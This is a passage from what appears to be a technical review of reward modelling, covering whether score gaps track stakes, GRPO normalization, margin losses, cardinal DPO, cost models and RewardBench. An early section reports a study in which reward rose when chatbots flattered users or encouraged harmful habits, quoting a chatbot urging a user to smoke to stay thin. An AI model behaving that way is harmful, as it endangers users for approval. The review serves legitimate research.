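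The same procedure produced the training and test pairs for BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. Jiang and colleagues say they wanted to measure whether the model had learned the intended ordering, and don't claim that it would generalize to pairs made in a completely different way. The accuracies also don't measure whether the score differences are the right size. On Safe-RLHF, adding the severity pairs raised accuracy from 66.1% to 76.6%, while the average score difference fell from 1.81 to 1.60.

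### Regressing reward on harm

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested how closely a scalar reward follows a graded measure of harm. Their reward came from a prompted language model, not a reward model trained on comparisons. Given a conversation, it predicted how the user would rate the last response, from 1 to 10. A second language model rated how harmful the response was, also from 1 to 10.

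They analysed 15,636 responses that 11 chat models gave during training to simulated users who wanted encouragement, such as someone looking for a reason to drink. For each of three settings, they calculated how much of the variation in reward the harm rating explained alone, and how much it explained together with features of wording and format.

| Setting | What counts as harm | Harm alone | Harm and wording |
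|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | 65% | 70% |
| Advice | Encouraging a harmful habit the user hasn't started | 29% | 48% |
| Therapy | Encouraging an existing problem | 5% | 24% |

The reward rose with harm because these users wanted encouragement. In one conversation from the advice setting, an aspiring model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot says she would "be a fool not to try". The reward followed harm most closely in the political setting, where the harm was flattery, and least closely in the therapy setting, where users described problems such as heavy drinking.

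Cautious phrases and refusals lowered the reward in all three settings. In the advice and therapy settings, suggestions to see a professional also lowered it, while asking the user questions raised it. Some of these effects were built into the experiment, because the reward judge's instructions for those two settings described the user as hating responses that refuse to engage or feel scripted.

Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the low figure for therapy may be due to the chat models producing safer responses in that setting, which would leave less variation in harm. The figure therefore doesn't show that harm had little effect on reward there. For example, suppose reward rises by 1 for each extra point of harm, and everything else that affects reward has a variance of 1. Harm explains 67% of the variation in reward if its own variance is 2, but only 5% if its variance is 0.05. The slope,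 or the change in reward per point of harm, would be a better measure of stakes-sensitivity than the share of variation explained.

### How far apart two responses look to the model

Even if pairs with a dangerous response have wide score gaps, the danger may not be the cause, because other differences between the responses can affect how training changes the gap.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of a training update depends on more than how wrong the reward model was about a pair. If h(chosen) and h(rejected) are the internal representations of the two responses and d is the score gap, then

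size of update ≤ (1 − σ(d)) · k · ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖,

where k depends on the network. The first factor is the prediction error. The last is the distance between the two representations, which tends to be small when the responses are worded almost identically. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the researchers found that updates did grow with this distance.

For the final layer, one can calculate the effect on the gap itself. A training step on one pair changes the layer's weights by η(1 − σ(d))(h(chosen) − h(rejected)), where η is the step size. The gap is those weights multiplied by the difference between the representations, so it grows by

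η(1 − σ(d)) · ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖².

Suppose the representations of a refusal and a detailed answer to a harmful request are 10 units apart, while those of two responses that differ only in the dose of a medicine they recommend are 1 unit apart. If both score gaps start at zero, one training step widens the first gap by 100 times as much as the second. This would be true even if the detailed answer were harmless and the wrong dose fatal.

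In the benchmark data that Xie and colleagues analysed, the two responses in a reasoning pair had the closest representations and produced the weakest updates, while those in safety pairs were much farther apart. Many reasoning pairs differ by a single mistake, just as two responses might differ only in the dose they give. When the researchers divided each pair's loss by the distance between its representations, accuracy on reasoning rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in four experiments. Accuracy on safety changed by between −1.1 and +2.5 points.

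These experiments measured training updates and accuracy, but not the final size of the score gaps. With enough data and training, a flexible reward model's score gaps should match the log odds of rater agreement, however far apart the two responses start. But many reward models train for only one pass through the data, so pairs that start close together may well end up with gaps that are too small.

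### Length and style

Length is the best-known surface feature that affects scores, but its effect now varies between models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model often scored the padded answer above the incorrect one, even though it did no better than chance at scoring the correct answer higher when the two were of similar length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the incorrect answer higher when the correct one was padded. The researchers suggest that efforts to remove the preference for long answers had overcorrected.

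Expressions of doubt also affect scores. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This could be a particular problem when stakes are high, because a careful answer about a drug interaction may admit uncertainty while a dangerous one sounds confident. The penalty for doubt would then narrow the score gap between them or reverse it.

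*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can affect scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that reducing a reward model's reliance on length can shift optimization towards other features, most likely flattery and expressed confidence.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes oversensitive reward models, which give different scores even to equally good responses. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an ordinary Bradley-Terry model sometimes scored the worse response higher by as much as 20, which would imply odds of nearly 500 million to 1 in that response's favor. The paper calls the size of these gaps "error severity", which measures how wrong the scores were, not how much harm the worse response would do.

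### Expert grades of severity

No published study appears to have regressed a reward model's score gaps on experts' severity grades. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of reward models that score individual steps of medical reasoning, labels errors from minor to critical. But a fixed rule assigns the labels, and the paper warns that physicians did not independently rate them. Only 17 of the 6,500 errors in its evaluation set are minor, which leaves little to compare the critical ones with.

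*ReEvalMed* (2025) comes closer in design. It rewrote each of four medical reports in several versions, ranging from harmless changes of style, through single and multiple clinically significant errors, to severe contradictions. It then tested whether scores fell steadily as the errors got worse. The scores came from automatic measures of report quality, but researchers could run the same test on a reward model if they also kept length and style constant.

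## What the size of a score gap does in training

Even if a reward model's score gaps matched the stakes perfectly, this would help an assistant only if its training used the size of the gaps. Some common training methods use only which response scores higher, while others also use how much higher it scores.

### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The developer can show this response to the user or use it as training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

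When a developer uses the reward model only to pick the highest-scoring response to each prompt, only the order of the scores matters. Multiplying the gaps by 100, or by a different positive number for each prompt, wouldn't change which response is picked. The developer also doesn't need to compare stakes across prompts, because picking a better answer about medicine doesn't require picking a worse cover letter.

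This changes once the developer trains a model on the winning responses, because a single network has to learn from all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every winner equally, whether it beat the runner-up by 0.1 or by 10.

Meta also used the level of the scores when it pruned its fine-tuning data. It counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks. The two criteria often disagreed. Such a cutoff compares scores from different prompts, although Bradley-Terry training leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. It could therefore favor cooking answers over legal ones even if they were no better.

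### Training with a penalty for change

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score as the policy moves away from the original model, because the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the original model's.

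For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Setting the values for A and B equal gives

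π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(gap/β). When β is 2, a gap of 4.6 multiplies them by about 10.

Suppose the original model gives the wrong dose of a medicine 20% of the time, so the odds of the right dose are 4 to 1. The table shows how often the model would give the wrong dose after ideal training and how often best-of-4 selection would pick the wrong dose.

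| Score gap in favor of the right dose | After training, β = 2 | After training, β = 0.5 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 18.4% | 14.4% | 0.16% |
| 2.2 | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.16% |
| 4.6 | 2.4% | Under 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 9.2 | 0.25% | Under 0.01% | 0.16% |

With a strong penalty, the size of the gap matters a lot. The Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 0.2 when 55% of raters pick the right dose, and a gap that small hardly reduces the errors. Best-of-4 selection nearly eliminates the errors even with this gap, but it roughly triples them if the gap has the wrong sign. A strong penalty limits that damage.

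Multiplying all the scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so a developer can offset a change in the unit of the scores by adjusting β. The ratio between two gaps still matters, because the same β applies to every prompt.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that they can do this when a fixed rule checks the answers, as in mathematics, because the rule is just as reliable on unusual responses. With β at zero and unlimited training, a sufficiently flexible policy would always give the highest-scoring response, so only the order of the scores would matter. But real training stops long before that, and one network has to handle all prompts. If a prompt has two possible responses and the policy gives one of them with probability p, the expected score changes with the log odds of that response at a rate of p(1 − p) times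 the score gap. At p = 0.8, the rate is 0.74 for a gap of 4.6 and 0.03 for a gap of 0.2. Training therefore fixes problems with wide gaps first, and favors prompts with wide gaps when improving the response to one prompt harms the response to another.

### Dividing by the spread of scores

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt and a reward model scores them. For each response, GRPO then computes

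advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a group has two responses. If their scores are 0 and 0.1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and 1. If their scores are 0 and 10, the average and the standard deviation are both 5, and the advantages are again −1 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score gap.

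Larger groups preserve the relative distances between the scores of responses to the same prompt, but not the overall size of those distances. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. If one of the 64 is flawed and the rest all get the same score, the flawed response gets an advantage of −7.9 and each of the others gets 0.13. These advantages are the same whether the flaw lowers the score by 0.1, as a typo might, or by 10, as recommending a fatal dose might.

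*DeepSeekMath* argues that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, because they are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question. This is a good argument for subtracting the group's average score, which removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, but it doesn't support dividing by the group's standard deviation, which removes information about how large the gaps on one prompt are relative to those on another.

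Several other methods handle the spread differently:

| Method | Treatment of the spread | Ratio of gaps across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by each prompt's own standard deviation | Lost |
| DAPO | Does the same, but drops groups in which all scores are equal | Lost |
| Dr. GRPO | Subtracts the group average and doesn't divide | Kept |
| RLOO | Subtracts the average of the other responses and doesn't divide | Kept |
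| Normalization over a batch | Divides all prompts in the batch by one standard deviation | Kept within the batch |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduced Dr. GRPO because GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the advantages in RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) equal those in Dr. GRPO times a constant that depends only on the group size.

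For answers scored as right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates how much weight each question gets in training. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores, a question's weight is the variance of its scores, p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. With the division, the weight is the square root of the variance. A question that the model gets right 99% of the time then has about 20% of the weight of a question it gets right half the time, instead of 4%. GRPO therefore gives more weight to rare errors, which may be useful if they are dangerous, but it does the same if they are harmless.

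The division causes a second problem when scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each score as a true utility plus random error. If two recipes are equally good and their scores differ by 0.05 through error alone, GRPO turns this difference into advantages of −1 and 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a prompt's training signal has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. Other things being equal, the bound is 100 times as high for a prompt with a hundredth of the variance.

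The experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* used a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges responses, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of another test. It made little difference in mathematics, where the scores contain no such noise. These improvements in general quality are evidence that very narrow gaps are often noise, but not that wide gaps correspond to high stakes.

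There are also arguments for keeping the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that it works as an adaptive step size, so training takes relatively larger steps on prompts whose rewards vary little. *GDPO* (2026) found that removing it can make training unstable when there are several rewards. In a tool-use experiment with separate rewards for correctness and format, a small model trained with GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, but never did when trained without the division. But *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain outcomes, and that removing it largely solves this problem. Overconfidence could do particular harm when someone asks how likely a lump is to be cancerous.

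Dr. GRPO preserves the size of score gaps by dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores, but this helps only to the extent that the size is informative. Suppose two prompts have two responses each. For one prompt, a response contains a misspelled recipe, and the score gap is 4.6. For the other, a response gives a wrong dose that is hard to spot, and the gap is 0.2. GRPO gives both prompts an equally strong training signal, while Dr. GRPO makes the signal for the recipe 23 times as strong as the signal for the dose. With ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, then, discarding the size of the gaps could sometimes make the strength of the training signal match the stakes better.

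### Margins for stronger preferences

The best-known attempt to make score gaps carry strength is the loss function that Meta used for Llama 2:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin m is larger when the rater stated a stronger preference. A score gap equal to m produces the same loss as a gap of zero would without the margin, so training pushes the scores of strongly preferred responses further above those of the rejected responses.

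If 99% of raters prefer one response, an ordinary reward model should give the pair a gap of 4.6. If all the raters also call the difference significant, and the margin m is 3 for that label, the loss is smallest at a gap of about 7.6. With the same agreement and an m of 1, the best gap is about 5.6. The margin can therefore produce different gaps for two pairs on which raters agree equally, but the gaps differ by only a couple of points, so the margin can't make one 1,000 times as wide as the other.

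Meta compared reward model training using two different sets of margins with training using none. The table shows accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test data, grouped by how strongly raters said they preferred one response over the other.

| Margins, from strongest label to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
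| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The larger margins improved accuracy most where raters' preferences were strongest and slightly reduced it where raters saw almost no difference. All of the changes were small. Accuracy measures only whether the model put the responses in the right order, so these results don't establish that its score gaps tracked how strongly raters preferred one response. The margins also pushed scores towards two clusters, one high and one low, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards.

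Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 but still collected the ratings of strength and used them to filter the data. It trained only on pairs in which the rater called the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". If a rater notices at most a slight difference between a safe dose and a dangerous one, the pair is left out of the training data.

### Other ways to use rated strength

Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference compares two kinds of reward model, using ratings and comparisons of the same responses. A regression model learns to predict ratings from 1 to 5, so its score gaps are in rating points, while a Bradley-Terry model learns from choices between responses. Neither kind had a large advantage on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response. The most accurate model, which scored 94.1%, was trained first as a regression model and then on comparisons.

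In the second stage, Nvidia multiplied the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the stated strength of the preference. Unlike adding a margin, this doesn't change the best gap for a pair if every rater gives it the same strength. It only changes how strongly the pair affects training. The best gap does change when raters on one side state a stronger preference than raters on the other. Suppose 30% of raters find a recipe with a nut warning much better, and 70% find the plain version slightly better. Ordinary training should give the version with the warning a gap of ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. With weights of 3 and 1, the gap becomes ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, so the version with the warning scores higher.

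*Beyond Binary Preferences* also describes a method that turns each label into a probability, such as 95% for the strongest and 65% for the weakest, which correspond to score gaps of 2.9 and 0.6. As with margins, a developer has to choose the numbers, and "much better" has no natural conversion into log odds.

Another approach asks raters which of two preferences is stronger, instead of asking for numbers. A rater might say that the safe dose beats the dangerous one by more than the tidy recipe beats the misspelled one. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses these answers to infer a separate margin for each pair. On the UltraFeedback dataset, this worked better than DPO with no margin, with a fixed margin, or with margins taken from the original ratings. The paper also found that a model that became more accurate by getting weak preferences right at the expense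 of strong ones could write worse responses.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues also use only the order of strengths, but they infer it from data such as response times or agreement between raters. Within each group of comparable judgments, such as those by the same person, their ResponseRank method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial item with a fixed strength of zero at the bottom.

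Suppose a group contains two comparisons, and the reward model gives the stronger preference a gap of d₁ and the weaker one a gap of d₂. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of the observed ranking is

e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1).

Training adjusts the scores to maximize this probability. The probability is 0.49 if d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 1, and 0.22 if the two values are swapped. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which pair has the wider gap. The zero item makes training also penalize negative gaps. With a single comparison in the group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

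In the language-model experiments, agreement between raters was the only signal that significantly improved results on RewardBench 2. With this signal, a reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training on the full dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues averaged their results over 30 runs with different divisions of the data, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

In a control experiment that replaced the strength signal with random rankings, ResponseRank still did better than the main Bradley-Terry baseline on held-out MultiPref pairs, but not on RewardBench 2. The ranking loss apparently reduces overfitting even when the rankings contain no information about strength. The improvement on RewardBench 2 with the real signal is therefore better evidence that the signal itself helped.

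Kaufmann and colleagues did not use these reward models to train a language model. They did train policies for simulated robots and a driving task, using differences in the true reward to measure strength. The policies generally improved, but the experiments were small and many of the differences in performance were within the margin of error. The results also don't establish whether agreement between raters would help prevent serious errors, because the strength signal in those tasks was the same quantity the policy needed to maximise.

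### Learning the boundaries between labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* proposes a loss function with learned boundaries between strength labels, so the developer doesn't have to fix them in advance. Training adjusts the boundaries and scores together to move each pair's score gap into the interval for its label. Without an extra penalty on the boundaries, both could grow without limit.

The paper compares an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way with one trained on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. On RewardBench, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 433 to 282. The average gap on these misordered pairs, the paper's "error severity", fell from 3.827 to 0.501.

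The decrease in the number of errors is a real improvement, because rescaling the scores can't change which of two responses ranks higher. The 87% decrease in the size of the wrong gaps is harder to interpret, because the paper compares the raw gaps without mentioning any rescaling. The new model's penalty on the boundaries also usually keeps its scores within a few points of zero, while the Bradley-Terry scores have no comparable constraint.

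Suppose one model's score gaps average 10 on the pairs it gets right and 3.8 on the pairs it gets wrong, while another model's average 1.3 and 0.5. Both models are equally overconfident when they are wrong, since their gaps on wrong pairs are about 38% as wide as their gaps on correct pairs. But in raw score, the second model's errors appear 87% less severe. Dividing each model's error gaps by its average gap on correct pairs would give a fairer comparison.

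In a more direct test of strength, the researchers used several reward models to predict which of seven labels, from −3 to 3, raters had given to new HelpSteer2 pairs. The model with learned boundaries was right 30% of the time and within one label 73% of the time. For models trained with margins, multipliers or probabilities, the researchers added boundaries after training, and the best results on the same two measures were 16% and 49%. The new loss function therefore brings score gaps closer to rated strength, although many predictions are still wrong.

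Better predictions of strength don't necessarily improve rankings. When the researchers randomly moved every training label up or down by one, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, versus 84.3% with the original labels. They interpret this as robustness to noise. It also suggests that the benchmark is insensitive to fine distinctions in strength, so a higher score on it is weak evidence that a model has learned them. The new method had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of language model and dataset.

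### Training on what people would pay

Ratings of strength don't say how many times more important one improvement is than another, which is why Whitfill and Slocum train on willingness to pay. They adapt DPO, which treats changes in the policy's log odds as implicit score gaps. For a pair of responses, let Δ be the change in the log odds of the better response since the start of training, and w the amount the labeler would pay for it. Their method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), minimises

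(β · Δ − w)².

The loss is zero when Δ = w/β, which matches the formula for training with a KL penalty, so an improvement worth $5 should shift the log odds five times as far as one worth $1. Ordinary DPO uses only which response is better, so it gives both improvements equal weight at the start of training.

The paper's first experiment compared two models that differed on only three prompts, which made it practical to ask labelers which model they preferred overall. By the impossibility theorem, ordinal comparisons can't supply this information. The labelers also chose between the responses to each prompt and said what they would pay for the better one. Each method then set how much weight to put on each model.

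| Method | Favored the labeler's preferred model, all 401 cases | The same, in the 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| CDPO | 90.27% | 91.67% |
| DPO | 83.29% | 33.33% |

The figures in the last column add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct if the labeler is indifferent. They imply about 12 such cases. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

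This is the clearest evidence that amounts contain useful information that choices lack. But the two methods agreed in 353 of the 401 cases, so the amounts changed the outcome in only about one case in eight. The experiment also tests whether labelers' amounts are consistent with their overall preferences. A labeler who missed a wrong dose when valuing the responses could easily miss it again when comparing the models.

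The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a large set of response pairs with simulated labels. A reward model scored both responses in each pair. CDPO learned from the difference between the scores, while DPO learned only from which score was higher. The policy trained with CDPO achieved a 50% higher average score than the one trained with DPO, and it scored higher after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000.

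Whitfill and Slocum call these scores the ground truth, but they come from Skywork-Reward, a learned reward model. Its score gaps have the same problems as those of other learned models, including the problems that led Whitfill and Slocum to collect amounts of money. CDPO also had access to the scores used to judge the results. The experiment shows that a training method can use the size of score gaps, and that doing so helps if those sizes are correct by definition.

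The third experiment used the same training procedure with the real CardinalPrefs data:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs with a difference in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs with a difference in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
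| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO's overall accuracy was about the same, but it was right more often on pairs that people would pay more for and less often on style. This is what one would expect if the method prioritized important differences.

The evidence is still weak. The gains on the weighted measures are 3 to 4 percentage points, and the results table doesn't include margins of error. The style percentages are exactly what 6 and 5 correct out of 9 would give, so that category may have been very small. The win rate on Arena-Hard, which compares responses with GPT-4's, rose by only 2.1 percentage points, although that is more than half its starting value. Claude's importance ratings come closest to measuring stakes, and on that measure both models favored the better response less than half the time.

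All three experiments compare versions of DPO, which Whitfill and Slocum chose because it needs less computing power. None trains a separate reward model on the amounts and then uses it in reinforcement learning. A developer who did this with GRPO would lose the ratios between prompts that the labelers spent extra time providing.

### Keeping stakes out of the score

A developer might instead use the reward model only to predict which response people prefer, and account for stakes separately. A score gap that accurately predicts how often raters agree can't also grow with stakes when agreement stays the same. Separating the two lets the developer check the reward model's calibration, and lets experts estimate harm without judging tone and layout too.

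The simplest option is to give each prompt a weight. The developer might multiply the scores by 10 for medical questions and leave them unchanged for questions about cover letters. With a KL penalty, multiplying a prompt's scores by 10 is equivalent to dividing β by 10 on that prompt. Multiplying the penalty by 10 as well would have a weaker effect, because the ideal policy for that prompt alone would stay the same. The weight would then matter only where improving responses to one prompt worsens responses to another.

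With GRPO, weighting a prompt's scores has no effect if the developer applies the weight before dividing the scores by their standard deviation. Making all the scores for a prompt 10 times as large also makes their standard deviation 10 times as large, so the division cancels the weight. A developer who weighted medical prompts this way would get the same model as without the weights. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this problem for a multiplier that it uses for a different purpose. The multiplier still has an effect if the developer applies it after the division, or removes the division and only subtracts the average.

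Prompt weights measure the stakes of the prompt, not of the difference between two responses. A question about chest pain would get a high weight even if the responses differed only in warmth, and a question about cleaning a bathtub would probably get a low one even if a response were dangerous. Within a prompt, the weight multiplies every score gap by the same amount, whether the responses differ by a typo or by a fatal dose.

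A separate cost model can distinguish between responses to the same prompt. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one model on which response is more helpful and another on which is more harmful. Raters also label each response as safe or unsafe, which gives the cost a meaningful zero: unsafe responses should have a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice, the policy learns from

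reward − λ · cost,

where λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The developer chooses how much harm to allow, and training finds the exchange rate between helpfulness and harm.

This makes it harder for better style to compensate for danger, but it doesn't make the size of a cost gap match the difference in harm. The cost model learns mostly from comparisons, so the gap between two costs largely reflects how many raters agree about which response is more harmful. Suppose a rude reply has a cost of 1, and 99% of raters say a reply recommending a fatal dose is worse. The dangerous reply would then have a cost of about 5.6, and training would treat six rude replies as worse than one that recommends a fatal dose.

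The limit on average cost has a similar weakness. If 999 harmless responses each have a cost of −1, the average stays below zero even if one more response has a cost of 900. A limit on the worst responses would prevent this but would be harder to enforce, since training may rarely sample them.

GRPO can also erase the differences in severity that a cost model captures. If the developer combines reward and cost before dividing by the standard deviation, a prompt where the worst response is slightly rude can produce as strong a training signal as one where it is deadly. *GDPO* normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which prevents one reward from dominating another but still gives prompts with mild harms the same spread of scores as prompts with severe ones.

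A cost model could preserve these differences if experts graded how much harm each response would do and training didn't then divide the grades by their spread. The developer would have to pay for two sets of labels and decide how much helpfulness to give up for each unit of harm avoided. A single score trained on willingness to pay leaves that decision to labelers, who may not have noticed the harm.

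## What reward model benchmarks measure

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score, which is usually its ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which it scores the preferred response highest. Ranking accuracy depends on which response scores highest and not on by how much, so a reward model can do very well on a benchmark even if the sizes of its score gaps do not track the stakes of the differences between responses.

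### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 2,985 prompts with one chosen and one rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In 100 of the safety items, the chosen response refuses a dangerous request and the rejected one complies. In many of the reasoning items, the chosen response is working code and the rejected one contains a bug.

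Each item is scored as right or wrong, but some items count more than others because the overall score averages the scores of sections of different sizes. The chat section has 358 items and the safety section has 740, so one mistake in chat lowers the overall score about as much as two in safety.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. Most prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are questions that people asked chatbots and that earlier tests had not used. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average than they did on RewardBench. Some of this drop probably comes from the format, because a model that ranks the correct response above any one incorrect response 90% of the time would rank it above all three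 only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

A reward model loses the same credit on this test whichever of the three wrong answers it ranks first, even if one is much worse than the others. For example, it loses as much for ranking first an answer that recommends twice the correct dose of a medicine as for one that recommends 100 times the correct dose.

RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, although they differ in size. The domain for precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", has 160 prompts, while safety has 450. Preferring a response that contains a forbidden letter therefore lowers a reward model's overall score 2.8 times as much as preferring an unsafe one. A benchmark could instead weight each item by its stakes, but someone would first have to grade the stakes.

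### Different gaps with the same accuracy

The table shows how several reward models would score on a hypothetical benchmark with only two items, the misspelled recipe and the wrong dose of a child's medicine.

| Reward model | Gap for the recipe | Gap for the dose | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6 | 4.6 | 100% |
| Every score multiplied by 10 | 46 | 46 | 100% |
| Gap for the dose shrunk to almost nothing | 4.6 | 0.001 | 100% |
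| Gap for the dose doubled | 4.6 | 9.2 | 100% |
| Slightly wrong about the recipe | −0.001 | 4.6 | 50% |
| Badly wrong about the dose | 4.6 | −9.2 | 50% |

A reward model that scores the correct dose only 0.001 higher than the wrong one gets full marks on a benchmark that checks only which response scores higher. But training an assistant on that reward model with a strong KL penalty would leave it giving the wrong dose about as often as before.

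Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of mistakes. The last two models in the table both score 50%, although one is wrong about a typo by a small margin and the other scores a dangerous dose much higher than the alternative.

### Why benchmarks count only the order

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that ranking accuracy needs only preference labels, which human annotators can supply. This makes it a practical way to score reward models, because nobody has to know how much better the preferred response is. For mathematics or code, a developer can often get the label by checking the answer automatically.

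Accuracy also allows comparisons between reward models that score on different scales. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models for social bias and found an average gap of 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another on the same measure. These gaps can't be compared directly because each model's scale is arbitrary, so the paper uses measures that depend only on which response scores higher. Malik and colleagues likewise convert scores to ranks before comparing how different reward models rate the same text.

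Only the order of the scores matters when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. A benchmark in which the model must pick the best of four responses directly tests that use.

The argument from selection is sound, but it doesn't apply to training methods that use the size of the gaps. The argument about units is a good reason not to compare raw gaps between models, but two gaps from the same model can still be compared because rescaling doesn't change their ratio. The cost of labels is a more serious obstacle, since a benchmark for stakes would need people who can judge consequences.

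Lambert and colleagues found that the sizes of scores varied widely between models, and that few models had scores that followed a bell curve. They left it to future work to identify which distribution would be best for reinforcement learning.

### The Ties subset

One part of RewardBench 2, the Ties subset, depends on the size of score gaps. It has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that each have several equally good answers. The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct answers.

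Malik and colleagues state the second condition as a comparison of two margins. On the natural reading, it is

lowest correct score − highest incorrect score > highest correct score − lowest correct score.

Here is how three invented reward models would do:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Blue | Brown (incorrect) | Correct answers all score higher | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
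| A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | Yes | Met (1.4 > 0.6) |
| B | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 | Yes | Not met (0.3 < 0.6) |
| C, which is A with scores multiplied by 10 | 50 | 46 | 44 | 30 | Yes | Met (14 > 6) |

The Ties score, which combines the two conditions, gives A and B different results, whereas an ordinary accuracy test would give them the same result. The Ties score also does not depend on the units of the scores, so a benchmark can test the size of gaps and still compare models fairly.

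This is a very weak test of whether gaps track stakes. It only requires a difference that matters to produce a wider gap than differences that don't, and a model that is insensitive to stakes could easily pass. Raters would agree that brown is wrong and would split over red and green, so ordinary Bradley-Terry gaps should pass. The rule also compares gaps only within a prompt, so a reward model could pass every item and still give "brown" a wider gap than a fatal dose in another prompt.

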